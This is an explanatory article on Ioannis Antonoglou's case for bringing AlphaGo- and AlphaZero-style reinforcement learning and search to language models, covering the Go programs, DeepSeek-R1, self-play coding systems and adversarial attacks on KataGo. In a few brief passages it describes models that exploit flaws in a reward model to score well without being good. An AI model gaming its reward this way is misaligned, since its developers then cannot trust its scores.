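# Ioannis Antonoglou on bringing AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning and search to language models

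## Antonoglou's work and how AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero learned

Ioannis Antonoglou is an artificial intelligence researcher who helped build the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero at DeepMind, a London laboratory. He is now co-founder, president and chief technology officer of Reflection AI, which develops large language models. These are neural networks, like those behind ChatGPT, that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. He argues that such models can keep improving much as AlphaZero did, by generating their own experience and learning from what works. This method is called reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error that makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The game programs combined RL with search, which uses computation to compare possible continuations before choosing one.

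Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012, when it had 20 to 25 people, as he told Turing Post in an early 2026 interview. He worked on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and then on AlphaGo, where he was in both the group that designed the search and the group that designed and trained the neural networks. The MuZero paper lists him as one of four equal lead contributors. Before leaving, he led reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, for Google's Gemini. He met Misha Laskin while working on Gemini, and they founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company first focused on autonomous coding. By early 2026 it had turned to general models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and it released the first of them, Beam, in October 2026.

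### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program that tried every line of play would have to search about 10³⁶⁰ lines. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reduced this number in two ways. A policy, the rule a system uses to choose its next move, limits the breadth of the search to moves that look promising. A value network limits the depth by estimating how likely the current position is to end in a win, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

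Chess programs had long judged positions with hand-written formulas, but such formulas were hard to write for Go. In a January 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou explained that chess players can count the pieces, while Go professionals rely on gut feeling to explain why a position is good. The value network was an attempt to reproduce that intuition in a program.

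The team began by training a 13-layer policy network to predict human players' moves in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online playing site. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. But the aim was to win games, and predicting human moves was only a proxy for that.

The second stage dealt with that. The team copied the network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This is self-play, training in which a system produces its own experience by playing against itself. Each finished game gave a result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the weights ρ of the policy p then changed according to the policy-gradient rule:

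Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here a is the move played in position s, and the derivative gives the direction of change that makes this move more probable. A win therefore raises the probability of every move the winner made, and a loss lowers the probability of every move the loser made, including the good ones. These errors average out only over a great many games. The policy trained with this rule still beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

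Self-play then supplied the data for AlphaGo's value network, even though AlphaGo relied on human data the most of the three programs. When the team trained the network on complete human games, it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of evaluating the position. The team therefore had the improved policy play 30 million new games against itself and took one position from each. The training and test errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The human collection could not have supplied 30 million positions from separate games, since that many positions, at about 150 moves a game, come from only about 200,000 games.

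The parts came together during play, in Monte Carlo tree search. The program grows a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation from all earlier simulations that went through the move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N counts its visits, the sum runs over all moves b in the position, and the constant k sets the weight of exploration. The bonus u is large for a move with high probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice eventually depends on Q. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there and passes the result back to every move on the path.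 After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo evaluated each of those edge positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end by a small, weak policy. The team called these quick games "rollouts", but in work on language models the word means one complete attempt at a task. A single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 a successor defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

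Self-play had a limited part in these victories because it improved AlphaGo's choices only through the value network. The search took its move probabilities from the network trained to imitate humans, which worked better there than the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The results of the search were not used to improve the policy.

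### AlphaZero and the training loop

The next programs trained on the results of their own searches. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which did this for Go alone. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

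AlphaZero has one network with weights θ, which takes a position s and outputs both a list of move probabilities p and a value v, its forecast of the result. The weights start out random and the program sees no human games, so its first games are close to random play. At each move it runs a search of 800 simulations, by much the same rule as AlphaGo but without the quick playouts. It turns the visit counts into a list of probabilities π and draws its move from that list. The same network plays both sides. At the end the rules of the game give a result z of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

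l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third keeps the weights small, which helps prevent overfitting. The updated network then plays the next games.

In an invented example consistent with the rule, the network rates three moves at 60%, 30% and 10%, and 100 simulations (with k = 1) visit them 25, 70 and 5 times.

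| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus u | Q + u | New training target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 25 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The first few simulations go to A, which the network initially gives the highest probability. As the search tries B, it finds better positions, B's average value rises, and most of the remaining simulations go there. By the end, the three sums are equal. The visit shares of 25%, 70% and 5% become the network's training target. Its old probabilities give a cross-entropy of 1.09 against this target, and a perfect match would give 0.75, the minimum. If the network had also forecast a value of 0.4 and the player went on to win, the first term would add (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. After the update, the network will favour B in similar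 positions, so later searches there will start from a better guess.

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes search as a "policy improvement operator". Antonoglou uses the phrase for any procedure that turns a policy into a better one, which the original can then be trained to imitate. In his view, a reinforcement learning algorithm consists of repeating these two steps. He told Sequoia Capital that people who work on synthetic data for language models are also looking for a policy improvement operator, whether it uses planning or some other form of computation.

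In the AlphaGo Zero tests by Silver and colleagues, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The training loop also needs the game result, z, because a search that relies on a bad value network can prefer bad moves, and a network that copied such a search would learn its errors. The result limits this problem because it is determined by the rules of the game, independently of the network's estimates.

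The same team also tested whether human games would have helped. They trained a network with the same design to predict expert moves, and it predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero did the same in chess after nine hours of training, during which it played 44 million games against itself. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Generating the training games took 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, while training the networks took 64 newer-generation chips.

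AlphaZero's training method is general, but the team trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of each game's rules from the start of training, and its search used them to work out the position after every imagined move.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose search uses a model learned from its own games instead of the rules. The model has three functions. The first turns what the program observes into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third predicts the policy and value from a hidden state. The hidden state only has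 to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

Antonoglou wanted to take this approach beyond games. He told Sequoia Capital that real problems are messy and lack clear rules, and that it is very hard to write a perfect simulator for them. He said MuZero had been used for video compression at YouTube and in a version of Tesla's self-driving system. In the paper's Go experiments, MuZero kept gaining from searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with, but in Atari the gains were smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed the difference to the model being less accurate in Atari. MuZero also still received its rewards from the actual game, so it was learning to predict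 a score that somebody else had defined.

### The same phases in language models

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of human text. In post-training, developers adapt it to behave as they want, often with RL. Antonoglou told Turing Post that AlphaGo's training on human games was the equivalent of pretraining, and that the self-play RL that followed is "what we now call post-training". Human testers also looked for AlphaGo's mistakes, as testers do with language models today.

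RLHF, the kind of post-training he led for Gemini, has no final score to learn from, because no rule decides whether an answer is good. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For ChatGPT, that algorithm was PPO, a refinement of the policy-gradient approach used in AlphaGo's second stage.

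The parallel is closer in the order of the phases than in the reward. AlphaGo's reward, z, was the exact result of the game. A reward model estimates human judgement from a limited sample, so a language model can find answers that score well without being good. Some tasks can be checked exactly, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known one. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Today's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are trained with RL on such tasks.

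Reflection AI has kept AlphaGo's initial phase of learning from human examples, which AlphaZero dropped. Antonoglou told Turing Post that RL at the frontier needs an extremely powerful base model to start from. He and his colleagues found no open Western model strong enough, so the company took on pretraining as well.

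## The argument that compute can replace human data

Reflection AI pretrains its models on human text, but Antonoglou doesn't think such text can keep language models improving indefinitely. He gave his reasons in the interview with Sequoia Capital, and they amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models have improved predictably as developers trained bigger models on more data, but people produce only so much good data, and developers will use it up.
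2. A system trained by RL doesn't rely only on existing human data, because it also learns from experience that it generates itself.
3. If developers set up the RL problem in the right way, they can "exchange compute for intelligence". With AlphaZero, bigger networks and more games always gave a better player.
4. RL can therefore keep language models improving after the human data runs out.

Antonoglou thinks some form of RL, a term he uses broadly here, is the only way to get synthetic data (data generated by models) that is good enough to improve a model.

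### Objections and replies

It is uncertain how soon human data will run out. Antonoglou's interviewer mentioned forecasts of about 2028. Antonoglou thought there was at least one more year of text, and perhaps another year in other kinds of data. He also argued that the internet doesn't always have the right type of data. Only some of its text explains a person's reasoning in detail. Models have learned to imitate that text, but to reason better they need to attempt problems and find out when they are right. This would be true even if text never ran out, so it supports his argument better than any forecast does.

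A more serious objection is that models often get worse when they train on their own output, which researchers call model collapse. Antonoglou accepted this but attributed it to the most naive approach, in which developers simply train a model on whatever it produces. He replied that new methods never work out of the box. By itself, that reply only expresses confidence. His idea of a policy improvement operator is a better answer because it requires a step that improves the output before the model imitates it.

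Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in three out of ten attempts. If it trains on all ten, its success rate will at best stay at 30%. If a check discards the seven failures and the model trains on the other three, its success rate should rise, because the check adds information about which attempts were right. The premise about self-generated experience therefore depends on how reliable the check is.

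The rules of Go provide a perfect check. Antonoglou suggested that for language, a reward model could provide the check, or the language model could give feedback on its own output. Laskin, who led the training of reward models for Gemini, told Kosner in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile published by Sequoia, that RL "works like magic" when the reward is clear, but that in most real situations it is fuzzy. With a fuzzy reward, extra compute also gives the model more chances to exploit the reward's errors. AlphaZero improved steadily in games with exact scores, which doesn't show that compute increases intelligence as reliably elsewhere. Antonoglou's claim is consistent with this, since he limited it to problems that developers have defined "in the right way".

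The founders' confidence in the conclusion rests partly on their expectation, reported by Kosner, that the gains from larger pretraining runs would shrink while the gains from RL were just beginning to grow. Antonoglou told him that RL is a simple mechanism that, "if scaled correctly, gives rise to superintelligent behavior". Laskin said there is "basically no ceiling that we know of", though researchers might still find one. Reflection has pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or word fragments), so in practice it has used RL to add to what human data provides, and the argument is about replacing *further* human data.

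### The AlphaGo moment and the AlphaZero moment

The two founders use the history of the Go programs differently in their interviews. Sequoia titled its 2024 interview with Laskin *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* (large language models). In it, Laskin called AlphaGo's combination of learning and search the most profound idea in AI. He said that language models already used learning at scale but didn't yet use search that way, which would put their AlphaGo moment in the future.

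Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that language models had already had their AlphaGo moment with the first release of ChatGPT, which showcased a decade of progress. They had not yet had their AlphaZero moment, "where more compute directly translates to increased intelligence without human intervention", but he expected it within five years. His view is compatible with Laskin's, because Laskin was comparing how the systems work and Antonoglou was comparing what they demonstrated to the world.

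A reasonable reading of "without human intervention" in the definition allows people to set up the training but excludes human work that has to grow along with the compute, such as writing more examples, judging more answers, setting harder problems or repairing new faults. People wrote the rules of Go, designed AlphaZero's network and search, and supplied thousands of chips. Once training began, self-play supplied new examples and stronger opponents, and every game could be scored automatically from the rules.

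ChatGPT doesn't meet this definition because its developers needed more human text to make good use of more compute, and they needed people to compare answers for RLHF.

Training a model by RL on problems written by people comes closer to replacing human data with compute. The model generates its own attempts and a program can check them, so for a while more compute produces more useful experience with no extra human work. But the model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Once it solves nearly every problem, almost all its attempts earn the same reward and it has little left to learn, as AlphaZero would have if it had always played the same weak opponent. People then have to write harder problems.

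A system that writes its own problems could avoid this by making them harder as it improved. It would still need a check that it can't exploit, and its problems would have to teach something useful, since it could easily produce endless difficult but worthless puzzles. It would also fail the definition if people had to keep correcting the check or redirecting the system. Starting from human data, which AlphaZero did not do, wouldn't by itself disqualify it, because that data would be a fixed contribution like the rules of Go.

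### Blind spots and reliability

Antonoglou also hopes that language models can become as reliable as the Go programs. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol after it misjudged his 78th move as a mistake and responded badly. The team then built a benchmark of such errors and tried several ways to remove them. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that the most effective way was to do the same things better and at a larger scale, with a bigger network, more self-play and then AlphaZero's training method. After that, he said, "we didn't have any hallucinations anymore". He added that a later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against people. By contrast, he said, an agent built on a language model might do something amazing once in ten attempts and lose its way in the other nine.

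However, a program that beats normal opponents may still have blind spots. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested for them at DeepMind by training a second program to beat an AlphaZero agent, which they had trained themselves rather than using the original. In Go, the attacker learned to win no matter how many simulations the agent ran, although more simulations made the weakness take longer to find. The attack depended on a scoring quirk, as human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent. In chess, the attacker could beat only an early version of the agent.

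*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a weakness in KataGo that scoring doesn't explain. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then to capture the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

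The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker, so it wasn't winning by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

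KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original attack, but the attacker became effective again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the original design had caused the problem.

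The table gives the attackers' win rates. Wang and colleagues obtained the first three results and Tseng and colleagues the rest.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Ring positions added, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
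| Ring positions added, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

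The defences helped. Attacks took more compute, and after the nine rounds the newly trained attacker nearly always lost when its opponent searched for longer. But that attacker had needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it was attacking. The "gift" attack, which was also new, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating the board then stopped it from recapturing.

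Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself sees only the positions those copies create. If the copies rarely build rings, the program gets little practice at judging them, and more games of the same kind may not help much.

Antonoglou may well be right that scale removed the errors on DeepMind's benchmark, but the wider claim that AlphaZero's method solved the problem of blind spots doesn't fit this evidence. He acknowledged part of this in the same interview, when he said neural networks are susceptible to adversarial attacks. KataGo also fell short of his definition of an AlphaZero moment, because people had to find the fault and supply positions to correct it.

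Ordinary reliability would still be very valuable in language agents, since most tasks don't involve an opponent looking for weaknesses. Laskin explained in Sequoia Capital's interview that it is hard to achieve because errors add up over long tasks. If an agent had a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, independent of the others, it would finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Antonoglou says agents should learn to detect and correct their mistakes, as people do. That would help with everyday errors, but KataGo usually detected its mistake too late to save the game.

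### The forecasts and their outcomes

Sequoia Capital published the interview on 28 January 2025, but Antonoglou probably made his forecasts in 2024, before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that September. He spoke of Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, as current work, named GPT-4 as the latest big advance, and counted 12 years since 2012. Nobody mentioned o1, although the conversation covered reasoning and RL and Sequoia Capital devoted another episode of the podcast to that model.

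His most specific forecasts concerned SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software problems and unit tests check the results. He expected agents to pass 50% in one to three years (about 2025 to 2027) and 90% in three to five (about 2027 to 2029). At the time of Laskin's interview, the best agents scored below 20%.

The interviewer didn't say which version of the benchmark she meant. From late 2024, developers usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, which the research group Epoch AI describes as 500 Python problems, most of which would take an engineer less than an hour. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on it, so progress was faster than even his shortest estimate. OpenAI later reported that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder version. At that pace, his forecast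 for 90% looks too cautious as well.

These scores probably overstate what agents can do. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the Verified version is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions during training. The public tasks in Pro could have the same weakness. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on companies' private code, where the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved only 38.8% of the tasks. The test has just ten tasks, so the figure is rough, but it is well below the scores above. Antonoglou had said that reaching those scores would require reliable agents. Agents reached them early, but it is much less clear that they have become reliable.

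His forecast about text is harder to check, because he also predicted that nobody would notice the limit, as new methods would be in place by then. Almost any outcome would fit that prediction. A year from the recording would have been some time in 2025, and developers, including Reflection, have continued to pretrain on human data since then. In early 2026 he told Turing Post that the rise of reasoning models had vindicated Reflection's bet on RL. Their rise does show that RL adds abilities that pretraining alone didn't provide, but not that the data ran out or that the AlphaZero moment has come. The five years he gave for that moment end in about 2029.

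### What he means by AGI

In the same interview with Turing Post, Antonoglou defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent that can do what a human can do with computer software. This is narrower than the definition he attributed to DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, a system that could learn to complete any task, and it leaves out robots and other physical work. He argued that building such an agent will take better engineering and better combinations of existing methods, but no "massive breakthroughs", though other goals might need new architectures or learning algorithms.

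He also named an unsolved problem for this kind of agent, which is how to work out during training which steps of a long task deserve credit for the result. AlphaGo credited every move in a won game, but that method needs a great many attempts, which would be expensive for tasks that take hours. Antonoglou evidently thinks engineering and ordinary research can solve the problem, though this is still unproven.

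By late 2026 the best agents could do some computer work that few people can. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. But everyday office work is a better test of Antonoglou's definition. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

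## Search and self-play in language models

Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that his approach to language models is to have a model generate possible continuations, evaluate them, and train the model to imitate the best. He also expected models to spend more time planning before they act, both in training and in use.

Laskin's view that language models still needed search draws on an essay by the RL researcher Rich Sutton. Laskin told Sequoia Capital that Sutton named two ways to use more compute, learning and search. Search means working out many plans and picking the best. Laskin thinks the best use of compute combines the two.

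He also saw search as the remedy for errors that add up over long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task only 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 95% of the time. Search can provide much of that improvement. Suppose the 98% model drafts two candidates for every step, and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever there is one. A step then fails only if both candidates are wrong, which happens 0.04% of the time, and the model completes 98% of 50-step tasks.

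Sampling can also serve as a policy improvement operator. If a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. With a perfect checker to pick out a right answer, the model therefore solves the task far more often than it would alone. Developers can then train the model on the answers that pass and repeat the process.

This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. With a 1% success rate, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer. With a 0.1% success rate, the chance is less than 2%. If an agent never completes its task, RL has nothing to reinforce, which Laskin called the sparse reward problem. He considered the software agents of 2024 a good starting point because they already solved about 13% of their test problems.

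### Three kinds of search

People use the word "search" for three different procedures in language models:

- Tree search builds an answer in steps and compares several possible next steps, as AlphaGo did with moves. It needs an estimate of how promising each unfinished answer is.
- In sampling, the model writes many complete answers independently. A checker, a reward model or a majority vote then selects one.
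- In long written reasoning, the model writes a single text in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails. No separate program keeps track of the alternatives, and the model learns through RL when to change course.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the first reasoning models with a detailed public account of its training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models. They trained the first, R1-Zero, to test whether RL alone could teach a pretrained model to reason. They skipped the usual training on worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model discovered.

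R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. One rule rewarded a correct final answer, or code that passed its tests, and another rewarded the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The RL algorithm, GRPO, then compared the reward r of each answer i with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only the reward for correctness is counted, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has more influence. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, much as every move in a game got the same result z in AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage.

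R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. A majority vote over 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

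R1-Zero's pretraining data probably contained examples of such behaviour, since it included a lot of worked mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues therefore also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model, o1. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary post-training. This makes it unlikely that RL only reproduced reasoning copied from earlier reasoning models.

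The base model still mattered. In early experiments, two general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) made no meaningful progress on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more did. This fits Antonoglou's reason for taking on pretraining at Reflection.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly on general requests. For the final model, R1, the team added thousands of conversational examples, further rounds of RL and supervised training, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The conversational examples lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, a drop the team attributed to the small size of that dataset. More RL on reasoning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%.

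Long reasoning achieved much more than sampling many answers from an ordinary model. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% without voting, while a majority vote over 64 answers raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to only 13.4%. Guo and colleagues explain that independent answers cannot build on one another. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning, but it shows that voting does little for a model that is rarely right. The two methods can also be combined, and voting raised R1's score to 86.7%.

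### Tree search and proof checkers

Guo and colleagues also tried AlphaGo's method. They had the model divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search with a pretrained value model to find solutions, and trained both models on the results. They planned to repeat this process, as AlphaZero had, but ran into two problems.

The first was the number of possible continuations. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, far more than the moves available in a Go position, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. The team limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the search then tended to settle on a mediocre line of reasoning and miss better ones.

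The second was the value model that guides the search. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains why such a model is hard to train for long reasoning. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final result is hard to predict from an unfinished answer. GRPO avoids this problem by using the group's average reward instead of a value model.

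Guo and colleagues concluded that tree search could improve answers when a model is in use, but that getting a model to repeatedly improve itself through search remained a significant challenge. They added that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning and search have worked with language models in formal mathematics. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calls the company's AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search algorithms to prove statements written in a formal language. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

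A formal language suits AlphaZero's method because a proof checker can serve the same purpose as the rules of Go. It rejects invalid steps, works out what remains to be proved after each valid one, and recognises a finished proof with certainty. The search may still waste time on bad ideas, but the checker keeps false proofs out of the training data. However, a person or program must first translate the problem into the formal language, and most tasks have no such translation. Hassabis also reports that a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but that description is too vague to count as evidence for tree search.

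Even in Go, a program can learn a lot without search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero from random weights, using self-play but no tree search. Its network estimates the value of every move, and training adjusts each estimate to agree with the network's estimates for the opponent's replies. The estimates first need to be based on real results, since all three attempts to start training from the network's own estimates failed, while all three that began with the final results of games succeeded.

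After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero had an estimated Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. Liu and Wang call this comparable to AlphaGo, but they mean AlphaGo's network playing without search, which they rate at about 2,200. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800. QZero was still improving and used very little compute, so its limit is unknown. So far, the result shows that self-play without search can produce a strong amateur, but not that it can match AlphaZero.

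### Self-play without an opponent

Self-play gave AlphaZero stronger opponents as it improved and a clear result in every game. But two copies of a language model repairing the same software aren't competing with each other, and the task doesn't get harder as they improve.

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that Go was a special case even among games, because one player's gain is the other's loss and a game ends fairly quickly. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, learned partly by imitating human games, and the company never released a version that learned without them. Laskin thought AlphaZero's method would work for everything if everything had an exact reward, but that without one, imitation was necessary in practice.

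A model can set its own problems instead of playing an opponent. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model writes short programs and inputs for them. A computer runs each program, discards those that fail, are unsafe or give inconsistent results, and records the output of the rest. The model then practises three kinds of problem: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. The computer checks the answers by running the code, so people don't have to write the problems or the solutions.

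*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) extends the idea to whole codebases. One model plays two roles and is trained on both. As the injector, it introduces a bug and supplies tests that expose it, and the system runs the code to confirm that the bug is real. As the solver, it tries to repair the bug, and the tests check whether the repair works. A failed repair becomes a new "higher-order" bug for another attempt.

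This is closer to self-play because the injector's reward depends partly on how well the solver does, so it can learn to match its bugs' difficulty to the solver's ability. But running code doesn't show that a problem is worth solving, and an injector may not produce some kinds of bug, leaving the solver with blind spots like KataGo's. Both systems still depend on people's work, since they start with pretrained models and the second also needs existing codebases. They reduce the need for people to write new problems, which is one requirement of an AlphaZero moment, but only where a program can check the solution.

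### Whether RL adds new abilities

If RL only makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already give, the model will stop improving once it gives them every time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL is limited in this way using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, and pass@k with a large k shows how many it can solve at all.

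Models trained with RL did better at pass@1, but their base models overtook them at pass@k when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at pass@128. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 1%. RL reinforces a style of reasoning that suits A, so the rates become 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 48%, but the chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

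With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. Unlike RL, training on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what a model could solve. They concluded that the base model sets the limit for current RL methods, but suggested that larger-scale RL, or RL over many turns of interaction with an environment, might overcome it.

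*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for the limit. In GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its ability. In the paper's tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points.

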